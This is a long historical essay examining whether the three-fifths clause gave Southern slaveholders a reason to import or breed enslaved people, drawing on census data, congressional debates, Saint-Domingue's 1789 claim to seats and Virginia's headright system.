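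The evidence is circumstantial. Smith finds the thesis convincing but acknowledges "no direct evidence" for the link with Louisiana. The argument for that link rests on the sequence of events and on Shugerman's reading of the sources. The sequence is suggestive, since the assembly voted to reopen the trade less than two weeks after passing a resolution celebrating the Purchase. It is also puzzling that coastal members would vote to make their own slaves cheaper.

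Smith's own research on David Ramsay suggests a less high-minded answer to that puzzle. Ramsay was a Charleston physician and politician whose medical society called for looser quarantine rules shortly before the trade reopened. He lived on the coast, but much of his money was inland. In 1792 he put his wife's entire $25,000 inheritance into a canal that would connect the back country's farms with Charleston. He had also inherited 7,000 acres of prime cotton land in Georgia. Smith finds no proof that any of this influenced Ramsay, but the family stood to gain a good deal from more slaves. If other coastal politicians had similar investments, they were sacrificing less than Shugerman supposes.

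If the state's politicians aimed to establish slavery in the west, they were also taking a large risk. *Slavery and the Slave Trade* explains that when they voted, Congress had not settled how it would govern Louisiana or whether the territory would become a state. A committee reported the first bill on 30 December, thirteen days after the repeal. The resulting act, of March 1804, barred the foreign slave trade from the territory around New Orleans and also kept out recently imported slaves. Congress did not let Charleston's merchants send newly arrived Africans there until March 1805. Western planters also did not depend on Charleston, because slaveholders in Virginia and Maryland were eager to sell them slaves.

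Even a successful plan of this kind would have gained little from the three-fifths clause at first. A new state gets two senators regardless of its population. Louisiana joined the Union in 1812 with two senators and one representative. The 1810 census had counted 41,896 free people and 34,660 slaves in the territory that became the state. At the new ratio of one seat per 35,000 people, the free population was enough for one seat, and adding three-fifths of the slaves was not enough for a second.

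Slavery could still have increased the South's power in the Senate by attracting planters who would elect proslavery senators. That would be a political reason to import slaves, but it would have been just as strong if the Constitution had not counted them at all. Shugerman's thesis therefore supports a broader claim than Morris and Martin made, that politicians may have wanted slavery to spread because it strengthened their section, with the extra House seats as a later addition.

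### What the rush was worth in seats

The 66,626 people who arrived from 1804 to 1807 would have added 39,976 to the counted population if all had survived until the 1810 census. At 35,000 per seat, that is 1.14 seats in a House of about 180 members. Smith's figure of about 75,000 arrivals raises this to 1.3 seats, and an older count of 39,075 lowers it to 0.7.

The reward also came slowly. The 1810 census first affected a presidential election in 1812 and the House in March 1813, more than nine years after the vote to reopen the trade. A South Carolina legislator who in December 1803 foresaw the full surge in imports could have hoped for about one extra seat almost a decade later, if the new arrivals survived and stayed in the state.

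Many of the slaves brought into South Carolina did not remain there. Merchants shipped about 2,000 to New Orleans, close to 30 percent of all the slaves who entered the territory in those years, and others went overland to Georgia. A territory had no vote in Congress, so the people sold to New Orleans did not add to representation in the House until Louisiana became a state. Cabot thinks South Carolina's own cotton planters bought the large majority of those imported.

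Judging by the census, the effect on South Carolina was smaller than this would imply. The state had 107,094 slaves in 1790, 146,151 in 1800 and 196,365 in 1810. The enslaved population grew by 36 percent between 1790 and 1800, when the ports were closed, and by 34 percent between 1800 and 1810, the decade of the rush. Either many of the Africans had died or been taken out of the state by 1810, or planters had taken other slaves out instead.

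Judging by the 1810 figures, the largest wave of slave imports in the country's history probably did not give South Carolina an extra seat. The state's counted population was 336,569, which entitled it to nine representatives with 21,569 people to spare. It would have lost the ninth only if it had had about 36,000 fewer slaves. The enslaved population had grown by 50,214 since 1800, so the imports secured the ninth seat only if, without them, that population would have grown by less than 10 percent over the decade. It had grown by 36 percent in the 1790s, and although smuggling and purchases from other states contributed to that growth, they probably did not contribute enough to make such a sharp slowdown likely.

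South Carolina's decision to resume slave imports may have given Georgia an extra seat in the House. Georgia's counted population in 1810 was 210,346, and it needed 210,000 for a sixth representative. With 600 fewer slaves it would have had five. The overland trade from Charleston could easily have supplied that many people, even though Georgia had banned imports in 1798. As with New York's tenth seat after the 1790 census, nobody could have planned this. If the ratio had been 36,000 people per seat instead of 35,000, Georgia would have had five seats with or without the Charleston trade.

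### Why Southern members voted for the ban

In December 1806 President Jefferson invited Congress to end the trade as soon as the Constitution allowed. The House passed the ban in February 1807 by 113 votes to 5, so most of the Southern members who voted must have supported it. Jefferson signed the Act Prohibiting Importation of Slaves on 2 March, and it took effect on 1 January 1808.

The South gave up future seats when it gave up slave imports. At the average rate of the last four years, a decade of imports would have brought in about 167,000 people and added 2.9 seats. This estimate is generous because planters were buying early to beat the deadline, but it is still much more than South Carolina had given up with its own ban in the 1790s. Members who valued the credit highly should have been reluctant to lose it.

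Southern members fought hard over the bill, but mostly over other matters. Du Bois (1896), in *The Suppression of the African Slave-Trade to the United States of America*, organises his account of the debate around what to do with Africans whom smugglers brought in, how to punish the smugglers, and how to protect the coastal trade between the states. Peter Early of Georgia opposed the death penalty for slave traders because, he said, Southerners "do not consider slavery as a crime". John Randolph of Virginia attacked an amendment against carrying slaves between states in small ships, calling it "the pretext of universal emancipation". These members were protecting slavery at home and the right to sell slaves within the country. Congress weakened the bill considerably to satisfy them.

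Morgan likewise finds that few members dwelt on the cruelty of the trade and that most discussed how to make a ban work. Abolitionists exerted little pressure. Morgan's *Proscription By Degrees* (2025), which includes his chapter on these controversies, presents the ban as the end of a process that lasted nearly half a century. It treats the Constitution as decisive because it made federal abolition possible in 1808. Southerners had twenty years to prepare for that date.

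Many supporters of the 1807 ban on slave imports also expected to profit from it. Virginia's planters owned slaves whom they could readily sell to South Carolina and Georgia, as an article from the History News Network notes, and the ban removed competition from the African trade. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney had predicted in 1787 that Virginia would gain in this way. In 1807 the coastal planters of South Carolina still had an interest in keeping slaves scarce, and the back country had just bought tens of thousands of people whose value would rise once imports stopped. Members of Congress who feared a slave revolt like the one in Saint-Domingue also had reason to keep new Africans out. Outterson's *Prohibition of the Slave Trade (1807)* describes the law as an uneasy compromise that slave owners and their opponents supported for different reasons.

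The three-fifths clause gave Virginia a reason to support the ban on slave imports. Virginians could welcome the imports as Southerners, because they strengthened the slave states as a group, but each slave who landed at Charleston and stayed in South Carolina raised that state's share of the House and slightly lowered Virginia's.

The vote on the ban is only moderate evidence that Southerners cared little about the lost seats. Northern states held 77 of the 142 seats in the House and could have passed a ban without Southern votes, so opposing it might have achieved nothing. But Southern members had shown they could win on a related question. From 1804 to 1806, they and their allies repeatedly defeated proposals to tax each imported slave at the ten dollars the Constitution allowed. They defended South Carolina's right to import slaves while it lasted but made no comparable effort to extend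 it.

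## The growth and spread of slavery from 1808 to 1860

The ban on slave imports took effect in 1808, and the enslaved population more than tripled over the next fifty years. The table combines census totals from the Census Bureau's *United States* (2002) with the SlaveVoyages estimates of arrivals from Africa that Statista reproduces. Each arrivals figure covers the ten calendar years before the census year, such as 1790 to 1799 for the 1800 census.

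| Census | Enslaved population | Growth since last census | Arrivals from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 697,681 | | |
| 1800 | 893,602 | 28% | 14,273 |
| 1810 | 1,191,362 | 33% | 72,475 |
| 1820 | 1,538,022 | 29% | 5,207 |
| 1830 | 2,009,043 | 31% | 410 |
| 1840 | 2,487,355 | 24% | 91 |
| 1850 | 3,204,313 | 29% | 0 |
| 1860 | 3,953,760 | 23% | 303 |

Natural increase means births minus deaths. Demographers estimate it by taking the growth between two censuses, subtracting the people who arrived from abroad and survived, and adding those who escaped or gained their freedom. In a 2020 research note, the historian J. David Hacker estimated births and imports for each decade from 1619 to 1860. He concludes that natural increase was the main reason the enslaved population grew rapidly, and that about ten million enslaved people lived in the United States over the whole period. Gunnar Myrdal's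 *An American Dilemma* (1944) puts imports before 1808 at slightly under 400,000. By those two figures, about 4 percent of the people ever enslaved in the country had arrived on a slave ship.

Officer and Williamson's *The Antebellum Slave Trade* (2020) found that natural growth exceeded imports in every decade but one between 1790 and 1860. The exception was presumably the decade of the Charleston rush. If so, their import figures for that decade are well above the SlaveVoyages estimates, by which natural growth exceeded imports even then.

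The enslaved population grew by 2.76 million between 1810 and 1860, while only an estimated 6,000 enslaved people arrived from Africa. Statista notes that most of them probably went to Florida while Spain still owned it. By Myrdal's figure, the annexation of Louisiana, Florida and Texas added about 50,000 more slaves, though the 1810 census had already counted those in Louisiana.

Smugglers left few records, so guesses about their trade vary widely. Myrdal mentions an estimate of 2.5 million people smuggled in between 1808 and 1860 and calls it fantastically high. Smuggling on that scale would account for nearly all the growth in the slave population, leaving almost none to births. The ratio of men to women is also evidence against the estimate. Engerman, Sutch and Wright, in *Slavery* (2006), explain that men usually outnumbered women by large margins where the African trade stayed open.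 In the United States, men made up 51.2 percent of slaves in 1820, and by 1840 the numbers were almost equal.

With the ports closed, owners could enlarge the total enslaved population almost only through births. But there may have been little room to raise the birth rate. Estimates for the nineteenth century are near 60 births a year per thousand people, and Hacker finds it difficult to see how the rate could have been much higher. Many enslaved children died young, however, so an owner who wanted more people for any reason could have gained them by keeping more of those children alive.

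The timing of growth does not suggest a political motive either. The South's share of the House was shrinking, so its leaders had more reason to want a larger count in the 1850s than in the 1820s. Yet the enslaved population grew by 31 percent in the 1820s and 23 percent in the 1850s. *Negro population* (2009), a chapter on birth and death rates, describes a similar decline in the growth of the whole Black population as a "continual puzzle". Growth did not speed up in the 1850s even though slave prices were surging, which suggests that owners had little control over it.

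### What owners gained from births and sales

A child born to an enslaved woman belonged to the woman's owner. The child's market price rose with age and peaked in the late twenties, so each birth gave the owner property that would gain value for decades if the child lived. Engerman and colleagues estimate that the total value of slaves rose from $291 million in 1805 to more than $3 billion in 1860. Both the number of slaves and their average price increased. Historical Statistics of the United States, which contains their chapter, estimates the enslaved population of 1805 at 1,031,796. That implies an average value of about $280 a person, compared with at least $760 in 1860.

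In 1859 slaves made up 44 percent of all wealth in the cotton-growing states. Their prices broadly followed British demand for American cotton, and Engerman and colleagues conclude that buyers priced them largely on expected profit.

Each slave added less political representation over the same period. Congress kept raising the number of people per House seat, from 33,000 in the 1790s to 93,423 after the 1850 census, which raised the number of slaves needed for a seat from 55,000 to about 156,000. At the average value in 1860, 156,000 slaves were worth about $118 million, which owners expected to recover from labour and sales.

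Many owners sold enslaved people to buyers in other states, which changed where those people were counted without increasing the total. Pritchett's *Quantitative Estimates of the United States Interregional Slave Trade, 1820–1860* (2001) cites one estimate that about 835,000 slaves moved from exporting to importing parts of the South between 1790 and 1860, and another of more than a million. According to Engerman and colleagues, recent work suggests that about half of them moved through the slave trade and the rest moved with their owners.

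Virginia lost the most representation as owners sold slaves or took them west. The economist Jenny Bourne calculates that the state held 42 percent of the country's slaves in 1790 and 12 percent in 1860. Its enslaved population grew by a quarter between 1810 and 1860, from 392,516 to 490,865, while the national total more than tripled. If Virginia had kept pace, it would have had about 812,000 more slaves in 1860. Counted at three-fifths, they would have added almost four House seats at the next apportionment ratio of one seat per 127,381 people. Virginia's owners still sold slaves or moved them because cotton land paid better than worn tobacco land and buyers there would pay more.

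Historians disagree about whether some owners deliberately bred people for this market. Formerly enslaved people described owners who forced couples together and raped women. In Georgia and South Carolina, women somewhat outnumbered men, and Richard Sutch interpreted this as a division of labour in which owners in older states raised children and owners in newer states bought them. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman replied that there was very little evidence of systematic breeding for sale. They thought owners more often encouraged large families with rewards and lighter work.

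Both sides attribute the owners' interest in births to money. Breeding people for sale would also have been an odd way to seek House seats, because an owner in Virginia who sold a young man to Mississippi reduced Virginia's count. The sale left the South's total unchanged, so an owner who cared only about that total had no reason to sell.

### Why new states were worth more than extra slaves

Even the smallest state had two senators, a representative and three electoral votes, so the location of slavery mattered much more politically than the number of slaves.

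*Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860* lists 4,576 slaves in Arkansas in 1830. In Virginia, the same people would have added 2,746 to the state's count, or about 6 percent of a House seat at the ratio of the 1830s. But Arkansas became a slave state in 1836, with as many senators as Virginia. By 1860 it had 111,115 slaves. The largest movement was to the cotton lands further south. Mississippi's enslaved population grew from 17,088 in 1810 to 436,631 in 1860.

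As in Louisiana, the number of senators did not depend on counting slaves, so the senators were not a representational credit. The three-fifths clause could add House seats later, as a new state's enslaved population grew.

Northern politicians had worried since the Louisiana Purchase that expansion would give the South more power. Rael, in *A Compact for the Good of America?*, quotes George Cabot, a Boston Federalist, who argued that if the three-fifths rule applied in new states formed from Louisiana, "the influence of our part of the Union must be diminished". William Ely, a Federalist from western Massachusetts, promoted a constitutional amendment to abolish the clause, but it made no headway in Congress. Some of these men suspected that the South wanted the land in order to gain power. Like the warnings of 1787, their suspicion is weaker evidence because it came from the side that stood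 to lose.

### The Missouri debate

Missouri asked to join the Union as a slave state in 1819, when there were eleven slave states and eleven free ones. Representative James Tallmadge of New York proposed that Missouri admit no more slaves and gradually free the children born there. The House approved his proposal, but the Senate rejected it.

The three-fifths clause was one of the main Northern grievances. Rufus King, who had objected in 1787 to giving states seats for imported slaves, was now a senator from New York. In his speeches on Missouri, he said that five free people in Virginia had as much power in choosing representatives and presidential electors as seven in a state without slavery. His arithmetic was right, since three-fifths of Virginia's slaves equaled about 40 percent of its free population in the 1810 census.

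King accepted that the original Southern states were entitled to this advantage, because the North had conceded it to get a Constitution. He denied that new states were entitled to it, and said that extending it to them would be "unjust and odious". Tallmadge and his allies took the same position, and tried to keep the clause from operating west of the Mississippi rather than to repeal it.

In these passages King was complaining about power, not predicting that settlers would take slaves to Missouri to gain seats. Most settlers who brought slaves were looking for land, and hemp was the only crop there that seemed to suit slave labour. In 1820 Missouri had about 67,000 people, of whom about 10,000 were slaves. The slaves added some 6,000 to its count for apportionment, too few to earn the new state a second representative at one seat per 40,000. The immediate gain was two senators, as it had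 been in Louisiana in 1812.

Some Southerners answered that taking slaves west would not create more slaves. Thomas Jefferson wrote in April 1820 that moving a slave from one state to another enslaved nobody who was not already a slave. He thought that spreading slaves over more land would make them happier and make emancipation easier. But Daniel Raymond, a Baltimore lawyer, had argued in an 1819 pamphlet that the enslaved population would grow faster if it had more room.

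If Raymond was right, a politician who voted for new slave states was helping to enlarge the enslaved population as well as move it. Census figures do not settle whether he was right. The enslaved population grew more slowly after 1830, while slavery was still spreading west, but its growth might have slowed more if slaveholders had been confined to the old states. Higher prices in the west did make each enslaved child more valuable to an owner in the east.

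Congress ended the dispute over Missouri in March 1820 by pairing it with Maine, a new free state, and banning slavery from the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of Missouri's southern border. The pairing kept free and slave states equal in the Senate. Members had fought for a year over a territory with fewer slaves than Charleston, so they were plainly thinking about political power. But they were trying to control where slavery could spread, and no one in Congress needed the number of slaves to grow to get what he wanted.

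### The campaign to reopen the African trade

By the 1850s the South was falling behind in Congress. European immigrants were settling mostly in the free states, where they counted in full toward representation. After the 1850 census the free states had 144 House seats and the slave states 90, and California's admission as a free state in 1850 had ended the balance in the Senate. A small group of Southerners proposed to catch up by importing Africans again. Unlike the critics of 1787, they defended slavery and said openly that more slaves would bring more political power.

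Leonidas Spratt, a Charleston newspaper editor, led the campaign to reopen the foreign slave trade from 1853. He published his case in 1858 under a title that called the trade "the source of political power, of material progress, of social integrity" and of "social emancipation" for the South. He argued that imported slaves would increase the South's representation in Congress and make new slave states possible.

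Spratt's example was Kansas, where Northern and Southern settlers had been fighting over slavery since 1854 and where the 1860 census would count two slaves. He claimed that ten thousand Southern masters had failed to win the territory, but that ten thousand newly imported Africans would have won it. The Africans would not have voted, but Spratt argued that slaves were too expensive to risk in a disputed territory, and that cheap ones would have established slavery there before its opponents could stop it.

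The share of Southern families who owned slaves fell from 36 percent in 1830 to 25 percent in 1860, according to Engerman and colleagues. Spratt also argued that lower prices would let poorer white men buy slaves, and he expected these new owners to defend slavery more firmly. This was a political reason to enlarge the enslaved population, but it would have applied even without the three-fifths clause.

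Governor James Adams of South Carolina gave the campaign official support in November 1856, when he asked his legislature to back reopening the slave trade. His case was mainly economic. He said that demand for cotton would soon exceed supply because the South lacked workers, not land. If planters could not get enough slaves, free labourers from elsewhere would fill the gap, and he feared they would bring conflict between labour and capital. "It is much better that our drays should be driven by slaves", he said, and he made the same argument about factories and hotels. Adams also resented the federal law that treated slave trading as piracy, because it implied that owning slaves was wrong too. In these passages he was concerned with keeping a slave society stable, not with seats in Congress.

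A speech by Alexander Stephens of Georgia is the best evidence so far that a leading slaveholder saw a larger enslaved population as a means to political power. Retiring from Congress in July 1859, he told his constituents in Augusta that "slave states cannot be made without Africans". Without more slaves from abroad, he said, they should not expect many more slave states. He presented this as a fact for them to consider and did not demand that Congress reopen the African slave trade. Stephens had no obvious reason to invent a political motive, and less than two years later he was vice president of the Confederacy.

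Stephens, however, was talking about states, because a new state brought two senators and required far fewer imported people than a House seat did. At about 156,000 slaves per seat, closing a gap of 54 House seats would have taken more than eight million imported people, twice the enslaved population of 1860. Even one seat would have required more than double the number who arrived from Africa in the rush of 1804 to 1807. The three-fifths clause was therefore a minor part of the political case for imports, although Spratt included it.

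### Why the campaign failed

Importers needed Congress to repeal the ban, but Congress would not consider it. An act of 1820 had made slave trading punishable by death. In December 1856 the House approved a resolution calling any proposal to revive the trade shocking to moral sentiment, with 57 members voting against it. James Orr of South Carolina then offered a milder resolution, which said only that repealing the laws would be unwise and contrary to settled policy, and it passed by 183 votes to 8. Most Southern members objected to calling the trade immoral but did not want to revive it.

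Money was a large part of the reason, because imports would have lowered the price of slaves whom Southerners already owned. With 3.95 million slaves in 1860, each $100 fall in their average value would have cost owners about $395 million. As in 1807, owners in Virginia and Maryland who sold people further south had the most to lose. Cotton planters who expected to buy might have gained from lower prices, but the slaves they already owned would have lost value. Any additional seats in Congress would have come later and gone to the whole region, including people who had lost nothing.

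Many slaveholders also thought the campaign was politically dangerous because it divided the cotton states from the upper South, whose support they would need in any confrontation with the North. In South Carolina a legislative committee endorsed Adams's proposal, but J. Johnston Pettigrew wrote a dissent, and the legislature took no action. In May 1859 a regional convention at Vicksburg voted 40 to 19 to call for repeal of all laws against the trade, but the vote had no legal force.

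Louisiana came closest to acting on its own. In 1858 its lower house passed a bill to import 2,500 Africans as "apprentices" bound to work for fifteen years, but the state senate did not approve it. The plan was meant to get round the federal ban. Because the apprentices would have been servants bound for a term of years, they would also have counted in full for apportionment.

Illegal ships brought in very few people. SlaveVoyages estimates 303 arrivals in 1858. In 1860 the schooner Clotilda brought about 110 more to Mobile Bay, whom Hacker describes as the last people known to have been smuggled into the country. Counted at three-fifths, these roughly 413 people would have added about 248 to the population used for apportionment.

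In 1861 the seceding states wrote a constitution that kept the three-fifths clause but banned slave imports from abroad, and Spratt protested bitterly. Northern votes could no longer block the trade, but the new government wanted Virginia and the other upper South states to join it, and it hoped for recognition from Britain, which had been suppressing the trade for decades. Secession had also removed the Northern majority that the extra seats were supposed to counter. The ban shows that Southern leaders would not give up much to enlarge the enslaved population, but by then they had less political reason to enlarge it.

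Some Southerners preferred to change the counting rule. Rael reports that during the secession crisis John Landrum of Louisiana complained that the South would have had sixteen more House members "on a total population basis". His figure is consistent with the 1860 census, in which the uncounted two-fifths of the slaves came to 1.58 million people, or nearly seventeen seats at the ratio of the 1850s. A full count would have added those seats at once, whereas gaining sixteen seats by importing people under the three-fifths rule would have required about 2.5 million more slaves.

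### Slaves in state apportionment

State legislatures offered a more promising test of the incentive, because each had many more seats than its state had in Congress. A few thousand slaves could matter to a county's share of legislative seats even if they hardly affected the state's share of seats in Congress. States also differed in how they counted slaves when dividing legislative seats among counties. Georgia and Florida counted three-fifths of their slaves, while Alabama, Arkansas and Mississippi counted only white people. From 1852, Louisiana counted its whole population, including every slave.

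Chacón and Jensen (2017), in *The Institutional Determinants of Southern Secession*, measured how strongly legislative apportionment favoured slaveholding areas. They studied the conventions through which six states of the lower South seceded in 1860 and 1861. Each state based its convention seats on those of its legislature. For every district, they divided the number of delegates by the number of adult white men and compared the result with the state average. Each additional percentage point of slaves in a district's population was associated with about 1.3 percent more representation per white man. By that estimate, white men in a district where slaves were 65 percent of the population had around 80 percent more representation than those in a district where slaves were 21 percent.

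This advantage mattered in the votes on secession. Chacón and Jensen ranked districts by their share of slaves and, starting from the highest, took just enough to elect a majority of delegates. These districts held 41 percent of adult white men but 64 percent of slaveholders, and nearly 90 percent of their delegates voted to secede. This is strong evidence that apportionment gave slaveholders power, but it does not show that they acquired more slaves to get it, which Chacón and Jensen do not examine.

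Chacón and Jensen found that slaveholding counties had extra weight in every state they examined, including Alabama and Mississippi, where slaves did not count toward representation. The likely cause in those two states is some other rule, such as a guaranteed seat for each county however few white people lived in it. Under such a rule, a planter gained no representation by buying more slaves. They trace the bias to the states' first constitutions, which in the older states date from the eighteenth century, so the planters of 1860 had mostly inherited it.

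A rough comparison of growth can be made from the census, using two states from each group.

| State | Slaves in legislative count | Enslaved, 1840 | Enslaved, 1860 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Three-fifths | 280,944 | 462,198 | 65% |
| Florida | Three-fifths | 25,717 | 61,745 | 140% |
| Alabama | None | 253,532 | 435,080 | 72% |
| Arkansas | None | 19,935 | 111,115 | 457% |

Slavery grew faster in the states that did not count slaves. Arkansas and Florida were frontier states, where growth depended mostly on how much good land remained, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of counting rules. Georgia and Alabama are a better comparison because they were neighbours, both grew cotton, and they began the period with similar numbers of slaves. If counting had strongly encouraged owners to acquire slaves, Georgia, which counted them, should have pulled ahead,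 but it fell slightly behind.

Alabama still had more new cotton land than Georgia, which could have hidden a small effect. No one appears to have tested whether slaveholding grew faster where slaves counted, after allowing for soil, crops and the date of settlement. Counties on either side of the Georgia–Alabama border would be a good place to start, since planters there faced the same cotton prices under different counting rules.

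## Colonies that gave no seats for slaves, and colonies that gave land for them

Georgia and Alabama counted slaves differently in their own legislatures, but as slave states both got extra seats in the House under the US Constitution. Colonies elsewhere offer comparisons with larger differences in incentives. In French Saint-Domingue, planters asked for seats based on the number of their slaves, and the National Assembly refused most of what they wanted. The slave trade there therefore shows how many people planters would buy when buying more brought no more seats. Virginia in the seventeenth century and Trinidad in the 1780s gave land to people who brought slaves in. Land was a much more direct reward than a share in a House seat, so any effect on the number of people brought should be easier to find there.

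### Saint-Domingue's claim of 1789

Louis XVI summoned the Estates General, the old assembly of the French kingdom, for May 1789, and in June its members turned it into the National Assembly. No colony had ever sent deputies to the Estates General, and the king had not invited any, but white colonists in Saint-Domingue elected some. The colonists wanted twenty deputies admitted. The Assembly provisionally admitted twelve on 20 June, at the meeting in a tennis court where members swore not to disperse until France had a constitution.

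The committee that checked deputies' credentials reported a week later. *Communes : discussion sur les élections de Saint-Domingue*, which includes speeches by Sillery, Delaville Le Roulx and colleagues, shows that the committee agreed to admit the colony but split over its number of seats, with eighteen members wanting twenty and eighteen wanting twelve. Prieur, who presented the report, gave the population as 40,000 whites and 500,000 blacks. Those who favoured twenty seats cited this population along with the colony's wealth, trade and taxes. Those who favoured twelve replied that there were only 40,000 whites and that the blacks should count for nothing.

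Charles-François Bouche, another deputy, calculated that at one deputy for every 20,000 people, the black population would bring the colony 25 seats and the whites two. The American three-fifths ratio would have given it 17 seats in all. Bouche wanted to postpone the question of slavery until a calmer time and proposed ten seats because of the colony's trade. Jean-Denis Lanjuinais of Brittany objected that masters could not represent their slaves, and asked the Assembly to leave slaves out of the calculation.

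The comte de Mirabeau, one of the Assembly's best-known orators, took up this objection on 3 July. *Discussion sur les élections de Saint-Domingue*, which includes speeches by Mounier, Pison du Galand and colleagues, records the debate. Mirabeau said that if the colonists considered their slaves men, they should free them and let them vote and stand for election. If not, they should remember that France had ignored its horses and mules when it shared out seats by population. He called the request for twenty seats "absolutely derisory" and proposed four. He also asked by what right 23,000 whites had shut out about as many free people of colour, who also owned property and paid taxes.

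The marquis de Gouy d'Arcy answered for the colonists that population was not the only thing to consider. He said that Saint-Domingue supplied about 50 of the 60 million livres that France's colonies brought to its commerce, and paid more than nine million in taxes. But he lowered the request to eighteen seats, because one deputy had died on the voyage and another was ill.

The Assembly voted the next day to give the colony six seats. Of the 756 members who voted, 523 chose six, 223 chose twelve, nine chose four and one chose eight, according to *Reprise de la discussion sur l'affaire de la députation de Saint-Domingue*, a debate among Fréteau de Saint-Just, Dillon and colleagues. Michel Le Peletier de Saint-Fargeau had suggested six, arguing that each of the colony's three provinces should have two deputies.

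Slaves still figured in the argument to some extent. Le Peletier put the population at more than 100,000, nearly twice the free population. *Kongomania and the Haitian Revolution* (Geggus 2024) reports that the census of 1789 counted 30,831 whites, 24,848 free people of colour and 434,429 slaves. Six seats were also three times what Bouche's rule would have given the whites alone, and the wealth that slaves produced had probably helped the colony get them. But the Assembly had set a flat number of seats, so a planter could not raise it by buying another hundred people.

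Gouverneur Morris had predicted in Philadelphia that counting slaves would encourage the slave trade, but no speaker in these three debates made that prediction. Lanjuinais and Mirabeau objected to masters claiming to speak for people they owned, an objection that applied whether or not anyone bought more slaves.

### Slave arrivals before and after the vote

The slave trade to Saint-Domingue was already very large when the colonists made their claim. Geggus (2001), in *The French Slave Trade*, gives 137,298 arrivals from Africa from 1785 to 1789, or about 27,500 a year. Statista's *Number of slaves imported into the various ports of St Domingue (Haiti)* gives 29,506 for 1788 alone. The trade grew after the Assembly's decision. Geggus estimates that slave ships landed about 84,300 people in the 26 months from July 1789 to August 1791, or almost 39,000 a year, about 40 percent above the 1785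 to 1789 rate. In 1790 more than 19,000 landed at Cap Français, the main northern port, a record for any port in the Americas up to then.

If the Assembly had counted slaves in full at one seat per 20,000 people, those 84,300 arrivals would have added about four seats, not allowing for deaths. The planters bought them without that reward. They might have hoped that a later assembly would grant them more seats, since the decree covered only the current session, but that hope cannot explain the trade of the mid-1780s, when no French colony had deputies.

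From 1782 to 1791 Saint-Domingue received 263,696 people from Africa, more than two and a half times the SlaveVoyages estimate for the whole United States from 1783 to 1807. Geggus attributes the colony's appeal to its markets. Captains wanted to sell quickly, at good prices, to buyers who had coin or did not need too much credit, and then to load a return cargo. Saint-Domingue's planters could offer this because the colony was at various times the world's leading exporter of sugar, coffee and indigo. Its coffee planters were also hurrying to cultivate new land.

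France's smaller sugar islands had no deputies before 1789 either, and they bought far fewer people. Over the course of the trade, French ships landed 773,000 Africans in Saint-Domingue, 217,200 in Martinique and 73,000 in Guadeloupe, according to Slavery and Remembrance's *French Slave Trade*. Ants plagued Martinique through the 1770s, and in the 1780s buyers lost interest in the semi-refined sugar that both islands mainly produced. Foreign traders also sold people in all three colonies, so the French figures may exaggerate the gap. Still, colonies with identical political rights could evidently import very different numbers of slaves for commercial reasons.

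Saint-Domingue is an imperfect match for the American South because its slaves died faster than they had children, while in the United States births exceeded deaths. Geggus puts normal deaths in Saint-Domingue at 5 percent a year and births at 1 percent. On a population of 480,000 in mid-1789, planters needed about 19,000 new people a year just to keep the number steady, and more in practice because so many newcomers died soon after landing. In 1784, 15 percent of the Africans who reached the two main ports died before being sold. The comparison therefore does not show how many people Charleston would have imported if the Constitution had given no seats for slaves, but it does show that demand for labour could support a much larger trade than the American one even where slaves brought no seats.

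### Fifty acres for each arrival in Virginia

Virginia's headright system gave land to whoever paid for a person's passage to the colony. The Virginia Company, which ran the colony until 1624, introduced the system in November 1618 and set the grant at fifty acres per person, according to the Library of Virginia's *Headrights*. Royal governors continued it after the Company was dissolved.

A claimant first swore before a county court to having brought in the people named on a list. The court issued a certificate, which the claimant took to the office of the colony's secretary to obtain the headright. A surveyor then marked out fifty acres for each name. Finally, the claimant returned to the capital for a patent, which gave title to the land. Claimants could sell a headright at any point before that, so the person who ended up with the land may not have brought anyone to Virginia.

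The colony was short of people but had plenty of land, and in the four years before 1623 the Company issued 44 patents of 5,000 acres each to investors who promised to transport at least a hundred settlers. About three-quarters of the immigrants between 1623 and 1637 were indentured servants. They were a controlled population for several years, because they had to work for a master in return for their passage. Some officials in England seem to have believed that the servants would get the fifty acres, but the Library of Virginia's *Research Notes 20* explains that in practice the land went to whoever had paid for the voyage.

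From 1635 Virginians also claimed fifty acres for each African they imported, according to Virtual Jamestown, a digital archive on the early colony. In July of that year, for example, John Upton obtained a patent for 1,650 acres, the allowance for 33 people. In the 1670s landholders claimed headrights for more than 400 enslaved people, which would have entitled them to over 20,000 acres.

Edward Randolph, the surveyor-general of customs in America, told the Board of Trade in London in 1696 that granting land for imported slaves was "contrary to the true intention of seating the country". The Crown had offered land to attract settlers, but a planter who brought in slaves added labourers who could never take up farms of their own. Francis Nicholson returned as governor in 1698 and ordered an end to headrights for Africans, and these stopped in 1699. Headrights for other immigrants remained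 legal until an act of 1779 gave holders a year to claim what they were owed, though by then few people had used them for decades.

### Claiming the same person twice

Claimants soon found they could get another fifty acres without bringing in another person. In 1637 John Chew received 700 acres, 100 of them for his own arrivals in 1622 and 1623. Sarah Law obtained 300 acres for importing one man, John Good, probably a sailor, six times. Ship captains listed their crews as immigrants and sold the certificates, then sometimes presented the same names to a different county court after the next voyage. The Library of Virginia notes that some prominent merchants and officials collected a headright every time they came home from abroad.

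The captain who carried a servant, the merchant who arranged the contract, and the planter who bought it might each claim land for the same servant, so a single arrival could yield 150 acres. Other claimants made up names or copied them from old record books. By the early 1690s, clerks in the secretary's office were selling headrights to anyone who paid between one and five shillings.

Misreporting was by far the easiest of the four ways to raise a count here, and the colony did little to stop it. Randolph thought people tolerated false certificates because they were "of no prejudice to any private person". The Crown lost land, which it had plenty of, and no neighbour lost anything. Seats in Congress differ because one state's inflated count would take representation from other states, whose members would have reason to object.

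Virginia also had a check on false claims, rather like the direct taxes that Madison hoped would keep the census accurate. Planters owed the Crown a rent of one shilling a year on every fifty acres, so a planter who invented ten people would owe ten shillings a year on the extra land. But officials collected the rent laxly, and as of 1696 they had never seized land for non-payment.

### Whether the land brought more people

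The headright probably brought some servants to Virginia in the early decades, because the land was part of the investors' return. But fifty acres were worth less than the cost of a passage, so investors also needed the servant's labour to make a profit.

The effect must have been smaller for slaves, at least by the end of the century, because the fraud had driven down the price of a headright. If a clerk would sell the right to fifty acres for five shillings (a quarter of a pound), a planter who imported an African gained a land right worth no more than that, and an enslaved worker cost many times as much. In 1699 the colony began openly selling fifty acres for the same five shillings, so nobody had to import a person to get land.

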